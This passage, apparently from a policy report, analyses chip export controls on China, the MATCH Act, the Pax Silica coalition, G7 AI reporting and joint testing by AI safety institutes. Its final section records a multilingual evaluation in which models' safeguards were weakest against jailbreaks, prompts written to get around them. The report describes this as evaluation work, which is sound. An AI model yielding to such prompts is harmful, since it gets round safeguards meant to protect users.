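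In the game's terms, the waiver was a reward for cooperating, and an annual licence is worth less because companies plan factories over many years. The companies may be preparing to lose their licences. The Standard's *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* reports that, according to sources who spoke to Reuters, the two companies had been testing etching machines from AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker. Samsung denied this and SK Hynix declined to comment. If the reports are right, uncertainty over American licences has helped AMEC get its machines tested by two of the world's leading chipmakers.

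Holding back a licence can also hurt the United States. SK Hynix plans to invest $45 billion in NAND production in New York. Wang (2026) reports in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* that Washington's delay in approving American equipment for the Dalian plant has put the New York project under pressure.

Tariffs have made American promises less valuable too. In trade deals reached in July 2025, the United States set tariffs of 15 percent on most goods from the EU, Japan and South Korea. In the game, a tariff that applies whatever an ally does about China does not affect the ally's choice, because it adds the same cost whether the ally controls exports or sells. A lower tariff for countries that align their controls would change the choice, but only if they expected Washington to keep its promise.

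### The H200 decision

The United States has also relaxed its own controls. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and the next month BIS ended its policy of refusing such sales by default. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips but still much better than most of what China can make. The chips must pass through the United States for independent testing, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff on them when they arrive.

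Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that keeping American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Nvidia stood to profit from such sales, but the argument may still be right. If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will find it harder to win them as customers. But every Nvidia H200 chip that reaches a Chinese developer adds to the computing power that the controls were meant to limit.

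The government also struggled to check the buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The New York Times visited the registered address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, the Times also found that New Matrix's owners had ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions.

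China itself then limited the sales. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that Nvidia had shipped very few H200s to China. In August, the Chinese government allowed some deliveries but required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of the chips they bought outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

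Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the three months to late October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. The decision to allow the sales has probably given mainland developers much less computing power than its supporters or critics expected.

It has still damaged the coalition. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 has less need for a chip made on ASML's machines, so the Netherlands gives up sales to deny China something that an American company then supplies. If this cut the security gain in the game from 6 to 4, A and B would get nothing from imposing controls together. According to *ASML Aktie* (2026), a German investors' report, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has complained that Washington allows sales of very advanced AI chips to China while demanding more restraint from its allies.

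### The MATCH Act

Many members of Congress want stricter controls than the president does. In April 2026 Republicans and Democrats introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in both chambers. It would write existing American controls on chipmaking equipment into law, so that no president could lift them alone, and would press allies to adopt the same rules.

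The bill would ban sales of immersion lithography machines to any buyer in China. It would also cut off equipment, spare parts and servicing for five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. Current rules focus on individual plants. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports the sponsors' argument that a company can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one. Covering the whole company would prevent this.

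Under the Senate version, the administration would first have 150 days to negotiate with allies, which it could extend once by up to 90 days. Officials would then decide whether each ally's controls were comparable. The Commerce Department would have to impose American restrictions on an ally's machines if the ally's controls were not comparable, diplomacy had failed, and further delay would harm national security. This would end the exemption that the Netherlands and Japan have had since 2024.

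Sponsors want to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Related bills had been stalled for more than a year, and the Hindustan Times attributes their new momentum to a security scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. A vote is likely around mid-December 2026.

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and has reason to emphasise a quarrel between allies, but Western outlets also report the Dutch opposition.

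The Netherlands already restricts exports of many of the machines in question, so the dispute is mainly about who sets the restrictions. Dutch ministers have asked other European governments to treat the bill as a threat to all of Europe, and the EU is being asked to examine what legal protection it could offer. One possible model is a 1996 EU law that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. If the EU used it here, ASML would have to break either European or American law. The episode has strengthened the case for European technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to make and control important technology without depending on a foreign power.

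Supporters of the bill have a good answer to some of this. Dutch and Japanese rules have lagged behind the American ones for years, especially on servicing, and negotiation has not closed the gap. A deadline would also reassure Japan that the Netherlands would have to act at the same time, an assurance the two suppliers in the game lack.

But a fixed deadline leaves the president less to bargain with. Amuse on X argues that Trump could get more from the Dutch if he could accept somewhat weaker controls than American ones in exchange for other concessions. The threat is also less credible because Intel, Micron and TSMC's new plants in Arizona all need ASML's machines. The United States could fine ASML but could hardly cripple it without harming them. Washington would be relying on ASML to comply before either government's resolve was tested.

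The November 2026 rule on remote access has similarly extended American law from machines to services. It applies to data centres anywhere that give a Chinese company more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need new authorisation for chips it has already installed if it starts serving such a customer. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make or package chips for other companies, to stop Chinese buyers from using shell companies in third countries. South Korea's Electronic Times reports fears that this will hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking business and Korean packaging companies.

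### What the controls have done to China

The controls have made advanced chips slower and more expensive for China to produce. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print the finest circuits in several passes on older machines. Industry insiders quoted by the Hindustan Times think that only about 40 percent of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80 percent. These figures are informed guesses, because SMIC does not publish its own, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's output.

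The effect on Chinese AI models is harder to measure. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The United States banned exports of that chip to China in October 2023, but DeepSeek could keep using those it had. Some critics think scarcity helped by forcing Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's success shows that the early rules left a large gap, but nobody can know whether the company would have done better or worse with unlimited chips.

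Early trade figures also need careful interpretation. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell 50 percent year on year in the last quarter of 2022, and Dutch exports fell 44 percent, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service. The new Dutch rules did not yet exist, so they cannot have directly caused the Dutch fall. The drop also didn't last, as ASML's sales to China later surged.

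### What the controls have cost members

The clearest measured losses are among American suppliers. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani and colleagues compared suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other companies. The affected suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits and employment fell. They did not find replacement customers in the United States or friendly countries. The study covers controls on many technologies, so only part of this loss comes from chips.

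American export controls have also hurt companies from third countries. *US export controls and the restructuring of global value chains* (Naked Capitalism, 2025) found that a typical increase in the controls raised the chance that a Japanese company's Chinese affiliate would close or leave by up to 2.5 percentage points. The paper's proposed explanation is that the controls made the affiliates' supplies more expensive. The effect was strongest in telecommunications and electronics.

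Companies often claim, with less evidence, that lost sales will also reduce their research and so weaken the whole coalition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation, alongside reports that one set of restrictions would cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. Nvidia has been growing so fast elsewhere that it can lose those sales without cutting its research. A toolmaker such as Applied Materials has less room to absorb losses, since China accounted for $8.53 billion, or 30 percent, of its sales in its 2025 financial year.

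Forecasts of what the MATCH Act would cost ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the act would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. According to *1/3 unter dem Rekord* (2026), JPMorgan analysts expect that it would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10 percent, which would be a serious but not crippling loss. Even without the act, China's share of ASML's sales has fallen from 29 percent in 2025 to about 20 percent in 2026.

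ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML stands to lose from the bill, but independent analysts have made similar arguments. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, 2024) argued that the existing controls were already encouraging Chinese chipmakers to develop their own tools and buy from other countries. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of equipment sales in China rose from under 10 percent in 2021 to over 25 percent in 2026. Chinese subsidies began long before the controls and must explain some of that rise.

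Chinese toolmakers are a third supplier in the game, and no American penalty can make them hold back. As their machines improve, A and B gain less security from restricting exports but still give up the same sales. Once that gain falls below 4, both countries would do better to sell, even if they trusted each other completely. That point is still far off for the most advanced lithography machines but much closer for etching and cleaning equipment. A coalition that tries to control everything is therefore likely to lose its members' support for controls on the simpler machines first.

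## Pax Silica and the AI supply chain

Allies that restrict chip sales to China lose revenue and get little from Washington in return. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica (roughly "silicon peace"), a coalition that also offers some rewards. It covers the whole AI supply chain, from mines and power stations to chips, data centres and models. Its architect, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, told the Financial Times that no existing group was built to manage the AI economy, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*.

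Washington seems to have chosen members mainly for what they can supply, and less for their politics. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that Australia has critical minerals, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and capital, and Sweden makes 5G equipment. Israel and Qatar both signed, although they are deeply hostile to each other. Helberg told Jewish Insider that they had agreed "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies" (*State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026).

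### What the declaration commits states to

The Pax Silica Declaration is short and not legally binding. The copy attached to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) uses the verbs "encourage", "seek" and "intend". Signatories say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect investors from dumping and overcapacity, and work together on minerals, chips, computing power and AI models. The declaration creates no secretariat, budget, voting rule or procedure for expelling a member.

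Signatories to the Pax Silica declaration agree to "seek to build and deploy trusted information networks", but the declaration doesn't define "trusted". A signatory that bought Chinese networking equipment for a new data centre would therefore break no rule, and other signatories could object only through ordinary diplomacy.

The closest thing to a promised benefit is an equally loose pledge that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They do not promise to treat every signatory as a trusted partner, or to exclude non-signatories from that group.

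The declaration exists in two versions. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a harsher one, in which signatories worry about "coercive dependencies" and control by "countries or entities of concern", a phrase that plainly refers to China. Those words are missing from the Japanese copy and from the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, the text the United States later offered to a prospective member. The milder version is therefore probably the one that states sign, and it requires less of governments that want to keep trading with China.

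Pax Silica also differs from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to American chips. According to the Atlantic Council, India, Singapore and the UAE were in the second tier and objected to being kept at least a generation behind the frontier. All three have since signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the new approach a "volte-face" and notes that it came with no licensing requirements. But the declaration doesn't remove any existing licence requirements, so signing it gives a country no new right to buy chips.

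### Who has signed

Seven states signed Pax Silica at its launch on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) and *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF. Other sources give more founders because they count everyone who took part in the summit. NE Global, for example, lists the Netherlands and the UAE among the first signatories, but the UAE signed in January and the Netherlands in June. Taiwan, Canada, the European Union and the OECD attended as guests. The State Department has added to the confusion by inviting ten countries, including three that signed after the launch, to a "Founders Retreat" in November 2026.

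| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| By spring 2026 | India, Sweden | 11 |
| By the end of the June 2026 summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Norway, Panama, Philippines, European Union | 23 |
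| By November 2026 | Italy, El Salvador, Paraguay, Portugal | 27 |

The exact dates of the last few signatures are unclear, and one of the countries in the bottom row may have signed in June. The published totals are easier to reconcile. Startmag reached 24 after the June summit by including Italy, which had said it would join but had not yet signed. ITIF counted 25 in August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also counts 25 (24 countries and the EU), but then adds Taiwan. Taiwan is an observer, as are Canada and Estonia, and has endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate joint statement. By November, 26 countries and the EU had signed, bringing the total to 27.

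### The AI Opportunity Statement

A second document, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement, has more supporters. Thirty-five countries and regions signed it at the coalition's second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. The Japanese Foreign Ministry published the full text under its formal title, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will explore exporting their AI technology together. The Emirati newspaper The National quoted Helberg as saying the statement reflected the idea that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

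A country can sign the statement without joining Pax Silica. Italy's envoy signed it at the June summit while attending as an observer. Italy had been due to join Pax Silica in Miami earlier that week, but its foreign minister cancelled the trip after President Trump and Prime Minister Meloni quarrelled in public over the Iran war, according to The Star's *Italy to join US-led Pax Silica AI initiative despite Trump row* (2026). Italy joined on 31 July.

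The statement also shows that Pax Silica has little to do with AI safety as other coalitions understand it. Neither the statement nor the declaration mentions testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. Both call for "trusted" AI but mostly use the word to describe suppliers and networks. When asked at the summit about the dangers of AI, Helberg spoke of threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity.

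### The EU's accession

The EU took several months to join. Startmag, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that member states approved joining only after American reassurances, and that eastern members in particular wanted guarantees of continued access to AI chips. They had reason to ask, because the Diffusion Rule had put several of them in its second tier.

In early June, EU member states' ambassadors authorised the Commission to join Pax Silica. According to Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026), the European Parliament held no debate beforehand and nobody published an assessment of the likely effects. The declaration is not binding, so the title overstates its legal effect, but the criticism of the process is still valid. A senior Commission official flew to the United States on 23 June to sign the declaration, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official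 at summit today’* (2026).

The EU's signature does not make its 27 members signatories. Seven have signed separately: Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. Estonia is only an observer. Separate signatures make some practical sense, because national governments control much of what Washington wants, such as ASML's export licences.

Lithuania's foreign ministry proposed in August that the country sign too. It hoped to attract investment and bring Lithuanian laser and photonics companies into chip supply chains, according to the Lithuanian Government Chancellery's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026). Lithuania does not appear to have signed yet.

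### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten of the 27 signatories (the original seven plus India, Qatar and the UAE) agreed to a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, at the Founders Retreat. Tulsa Today published the full declaration with the State Department's announcement. The ten signatories call protecting AI supply chains a "shared endeavor" and define two kinds of things that need protecting.

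Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge and the means of producing them, if a hostile actor could use them to gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage". The definition could cover a lithography machine, the software that runs it and what its engineers know.

The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems, communications networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The definition covers exposure of data as well as physical disruption. A port could therefore raise concerns without any disruption to shipping if a hostile government could use its cargo records to see where AI chips were going.

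The signatories named no hostile actors, listed no particular technologies and set no minimum level of protection. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* reports that they agreed to share a list of high-priority technologies, but the published text contains only the two definitions. The San Francisco Declaration is at most an early step towards a list like CoCom's, which customs officers could use to check which machines needed approval.

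The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation along the AI supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The official names use "super intelligence" or "SI", the US government's new term for AI. According to a footnote, the term means "artificial intelligence" for some participants, so some partners were evidently uncomfortable with it.

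The Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to sign within days, according to an Italian newspaper report cited in Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI*. None of the four appears to have done so by the end of November. The absence of Sweden and the Netherlands matters most to the new group's plans, because they are home to Ericsson and ASML. Key4biz says Brussels had objected to the vague definitions, the term "super intelligence" and possible limits on the EU's freedom to regulate. The objection to vague definitions is serious, because a government that accepts a broad category of "sensitive technologies" now may come under pressure to restrict particular exports later, and the declaration promises it no chips or investment in return.

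### Money promised and money spent

Washington has announced many projects under the Pax Silica name but has shown few results. Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, supports the initiative but found "few tangible outcomes" after the June summit.

The most developed project is Pax Pass, which is meant to speed AI-related cargo through Panama. A company would have its shipment checked and approved in advance, and software would assess the risk, so customs officers could clear it faster. Jewish Insider reports a US commitment of $50 million. Bean writes that the administration requested $50 billion from Congress, but this is probably a slip, because the figure is hard to believe for a pilot project in one country.

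| Benefit | What has been announced | How far it has got | Is it reserved for members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Pass | Faster cargo clearance, starting in Panama | US commitment of $50 million; no reported spending | No. The second phase includes Indonesia, which has not signed |
| Investor consortium and fund | Money from SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE | Proposed; no clear project by the summer | Unclear |
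| Economic security zones | Industrial sites in the Philippines and Kazakhstan | Planned | Each zone mainly benefits its host |
| Foundry School | Training and a shared curriculum, with Stanford University | Launched in June, with an agreement with Stanford to follow | Intended for members |
| "Concierge" service | Help with buying American AI products | Offered | Yes, but outsiders can buy the same products |

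The $50 million is committed public money, but no public account shows that anyone has spent it. The investment is even less certain. The Atlantic Council says at least three members have made commitments through their sovereign wealth funds, while Bean describes the money from SoftBank, Temasek and Mubadala as proposed. Both descriptions could be accurate if the investors have promised capital but not chosen projects.

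Some of the benefits also favour American companies. Under a separate Commerce Department programme, groups of companies can win government support for exporting complete packages of AI technology. Foreign companies appear to be ineligible to join these groups, according to the Atlantic Council. A Japanese chipmaker might therefore have no part in these exports even if its government signs the declaration.

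### The draft letter on "duplicative initiatives"

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter that would have made membership more demanding (report carried by GDN Online). The department had addressed it to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, including those that had never joined Pax Silica.

The department called signing the declaration "a commitment" that was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that countries should "choose deliberately".

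The draft doesn't mention China, but Reuters read it as a warning not to join WAICO, the organisation China launched in July. Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves, was the only country known to have joined both groups. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the letter as an attempt to make up for the declaration's lack of binding force.

The draft was too vague for a recipient to be sure what it prohibited. Full membership of WAICO would presumably count as "duplicative", but it was unclear whether taking part in a Chinese-led research project or attending a WAICO meeting as an observer would too. The letter would leave Washington to decide case by case.

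It is also unclear whether anyone received it. The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when the department planned to send it, and the department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". No later report appears to confirm that it was sent. The San Francisco Declaration, signed three months later, has no rule against joining rival groups, and Kazakhstan is still a Pax Silica signatory.

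### How far Pax Silica is a club

Pax Silica comes closest to meeting two of Nordhaus's four conditions for a successful club, which are that members benefit from joining and that they don't want to leave. A government gives up almost nothing by signing, so even a small chance of investment makes membership worthwhile, and no member has a strong reason to leave. The coalition does worse on the other two conditions, which are having a valuable benefit to share and being able to exclude outsiders from it.

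Pax Silica's main aim is to reduce dependence on China, which does about 90 percent of the world's rare earth processing, according to the Hindustan Times. If members paid for a new refinery in Australia, a Brazilian manufacturer could buy from it too, and China would lose some leverage over Brazil even though Brazil never signed. Members could reserve the benefit for themselves through offtake agreements, which are contracts to buy a plant's output in advance. Bean wants the coalition to announce some, but it doesn't seem to have done so yet.

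Countries can also get American help with minerals without joining. The Lithuanian note records that Poland and Malaysia have signed a separate US agreement on mineral supplies, and neither has signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

Countries lose little by staying out of Pax Silica. They miss the working groups, some contacts with investors and perhaps faster customs clearance. The heavy penalties come from export controls, which are governed by separate rules. Even joining the inner group does not protect a country from these controls. American officials tightened chip licensing for Singapore the day after it signed the San Francisco Declaration.

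Signatories give up little and face weak penalties, which helps explain why the coalition grew from 7 signatories to 27 within a year. A Pax Silica signatory can keep its outside option, which the state in the earlier worked example had to give up to join the club. To use invented figures, if the coalition offers a state benefits worth 2, complying takes away 1, and a rival coalition offers something worth 3, a state that can join both gains 4 in total.

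The draft letter would have made the state choose between Pax Silica and the rival. It would gain 1 from Pax Silica or 3 from the rival, so it would leave Pax Silica. A close American ally that valued the rival's offer at only 0.5 would stay, but it was never likely to leave for the rival. A demand for exclusivity therefore works best on the members Washington worries about least. To keep the others, the United States would have to offer more than 2 in extra benefits or threaten an equally large loss, for example by refusing chip licences. Neither published account of the draft mentions such a threat.

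The hub-and-spoke structure gives Washington another way to apply pressure. Bean points out that the United States deals with partners through bilateral agreements as well as the common declaration. It could drop the planned zone in Kazakhstan without expelling Kazakhstan from anything. That makes punishment easier, but it also leaves members dependent on American decisions instead of rules that apply to everyone.

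The members have no comparable leverage over the United States. When they met in Washington in June, the Commerce Department's order still barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. The order made no exception for Pax Silica members, and they had no committee to which they could appeal. When The National asked about the order, a State Department representative said that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

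## The G7 and the network of AI safety institutes

Two other small groups work on the problem of testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, which Pax Silica's founding documents don't mention. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU taking part) has written voluntary rules for AI developers. A network of government institutes from ten members has worked on methods for testing models. Neither can block a supply chain, so both depend on companies and other governments choosing to use what they publish.

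### The Hiroshima Process

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process when it hosted the G7 summit in May 2023. That October the group published eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and a code of conduct covering the same points in more detail. Under the code, which carries no penalties, developers should look for risks before and after release, protect model weights from theft, publish what their systems can and cannot safely do, and label AI-generated content where they can.

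In May 2024 Japan launched a wider Friends Group with 49 countries and regions. Its members support the principles and the code but don't get a seat at the G7 or take on any legal duty. The arrangement resembles the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which later members endorsed norms the founders had already set.

The code gave outsiders no way to tell whether companies followed it, so in 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to design a way to monitor it (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). The OECD tested a reporting framework that summer and launched it in February 2025 (Perset, Gealy and Fialho Esposito, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, 2025).

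An organisation that wants to take part fills in a questionnaire. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists seven subjects, including how the organisation identifies risks, secures its information and authenticates content. The OECD publishes the answers in full but warns that it does not review or verify them, and that a listing does not certify that a company complies with the code.

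### What companies have filed

Nineteen organisations took part in the first round in April 2025, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026, from about 44 organisations, many of which filed in both years.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among those that filed twice. Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are absent from the list. Many of the other organizations on the list use AI but do not build frontier models, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in South Korea. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much frontier development the code covers.

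The list also suggests that companies file when their own government encourages them to. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency. That was more than from any other country.

More than 50 organisations promised in May 2026 to report under a revised version of the framework, according to the OECD (2026). By late November, about 20 of them had filed a report that year. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that had not, and they cannot be penalised for the delay. Amazon and SoftBank had each reported the year before.

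Companies have several reasons to take part even though the OECD gives them no certificate. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* found that some want to influence future regulation or show that they are ready for it, while others use their reports to reassure business customers. Preparing a report also makes departments compare what they do. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues' Brookings Institution study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), likewise concluded that companies got internal and external value from the first round.

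Bogen and colleagues credit the framework's flexibility with attracting many kinds of organisation, but flexible questions also make the reports hard to compare. Even their length varies, with the annex by Bogen and colleagues listing 10 pages for the Japanese company ABEJA, 18 for Hitachi and 23 for Amazon. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, reports that the OECD's own analysis of 20 filings found wide variation, partly because the form had so little structure. The analysis also found that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the good practice in these reports may therefore come from binding European law, and companies might have adopted it without the G7 code.

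The most serious criticism comes from *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, which points out that under the original form a company could describe its risk management without naming a single risk it faced. For example, a developer could write that it tests every model before release without saying whether it tests for help with cyberattacks or any other specific risk.

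Version 2.0, launched in May 2026, fixes part of this. It replaces open questions with structured ones, gives model developers a different set from companies that only use AI, and includes explicit questions about systemic risks and AI agents. *Unmitigated?* recommends that each company also match its safeguards to particular risks, using an existing catalogue. One published by the US standards agency NIST lists 72 kinds of practice. Reports in that form would show which risks a company had left without a safeguard, but not whether the safeguards worked, because the OECD doesn't check what companies report.

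### The summits of 2025 and 2026

The reporting framework has kept developing while G7 leaders have turned to other subjects. At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, they concentrated on getting more people and companies to use AI. They promised a roadmap to help smaller companies adopt it and a competition to find uses for it in government, neither of which sets expectations for frontier developers.

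The 2026 summit in Evian returned to the dangers of AI, but mostly to specific ones, such as risks to children. According to The AI Track's *G7 AI Talks Put U.S. Model Access and China in Focus* (2026), leaders discussed access to American models, ordered a study of frontier AI's economic effects, and called for age checks, parental controls and safer chatbots for children. The article mentions no new duties for developers. The G7 wrote its code in about five months in 2023, and in the three years since, it has improved the paperwork but not strengthened the commitments.

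### From Seoul to San Diego

Unlike a questionnaire, a government institute can check a developer's claims if it has the staff and access to the model. Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their institutes and offices launched a network in San Francisco that November. Kenya joined the network although it had not signed the statement. Germany and Italy had signed but have no seats of their own, so they take part only through the EU.

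The network began with three subjects: the risks of AI-generated content, testing of AI systems, and risk assessment for the most advanced ones. Its work soon slowed. According to a Korean-language presentation by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the network had no settled leadership between February and July 2025, after the change of administration in Washington. In that period, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

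At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name too. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to the pace of AI development and says Britain became the network's coordinator.

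The American government gives a more political reason for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI participates to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A narrower focus on measurement probably helped keep the United States in the network, because members can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on how dangerous it is or what a government should do about the result.

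The network last met publicly in Seoul in July 2026, where it released its first guidance on good testing practice. The members plan more guidance, especially on AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### The members and what they can test

Only the American and British institutes are publicly known to test frontier models regularly before release. Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that the two had tested an Anthropic model together by the time of the San Francisco launch. Chatham House writes that only a handful of institutes can independently verify developers' claims, and that governments mostly rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. The British institute's access proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked two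 developers to temporarily withhold their newest models from it.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models on the European market. This power is more useful for investigating a model that people are already using than for finding dangers before release.

The other members' technical roles also differ widely. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the published records of the network's three joint tests to see which institutes had run the models themselves.

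| Member | Main documented work in the joint tests |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Led or co-led all three and ran models in each |
| United Kingdom | Co-led the first and led the cybersecurity part of the third |
| United States | Co-led the first; did not take part in the third |
| Australia | Ran models in the second and third |
| Japan | Ran its own Japanese-language tests in the second |
| France | Wrote new tasks and ran variations in the third |
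| South Korea | Ran variations in the third |
| European Union | Ran cybersecurity tests in the third |
| Canada | Translated, annotated and analysed; no documented model runs |
| Kenya | Wrote new tasks, translated and annotated; no documented model runs |

### The first joint test: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same results, so they chose easy public tests, including school mathematics problems and a reading test with some unanswerable questions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores.

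| Institute | Mathematics, first result (%) | Mathematics, after correction (%) | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first mathematics score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to pick out the final number. After they corrected for these differences, the gap between Singapore and the United States almost disappeared.

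The reading scores differed because the American team had spent more time improving its instructions to the model and had let it reason before answering, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. None of the teams had made a mistake, but they had measured slightly different things, since the American score is closer to what the model can do with skilled help. If a law had required a score of 80, the same model would have passed the American test and failed the British and Singaporean ones.

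### The second joint test: ten languages

The second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from nine members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two more models that anyone can download. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. The other institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts and judged the answers in languages their staff knew. Australia and Japan also repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether different computing set-ups changed the results.

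On average, human reviewers found 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them.

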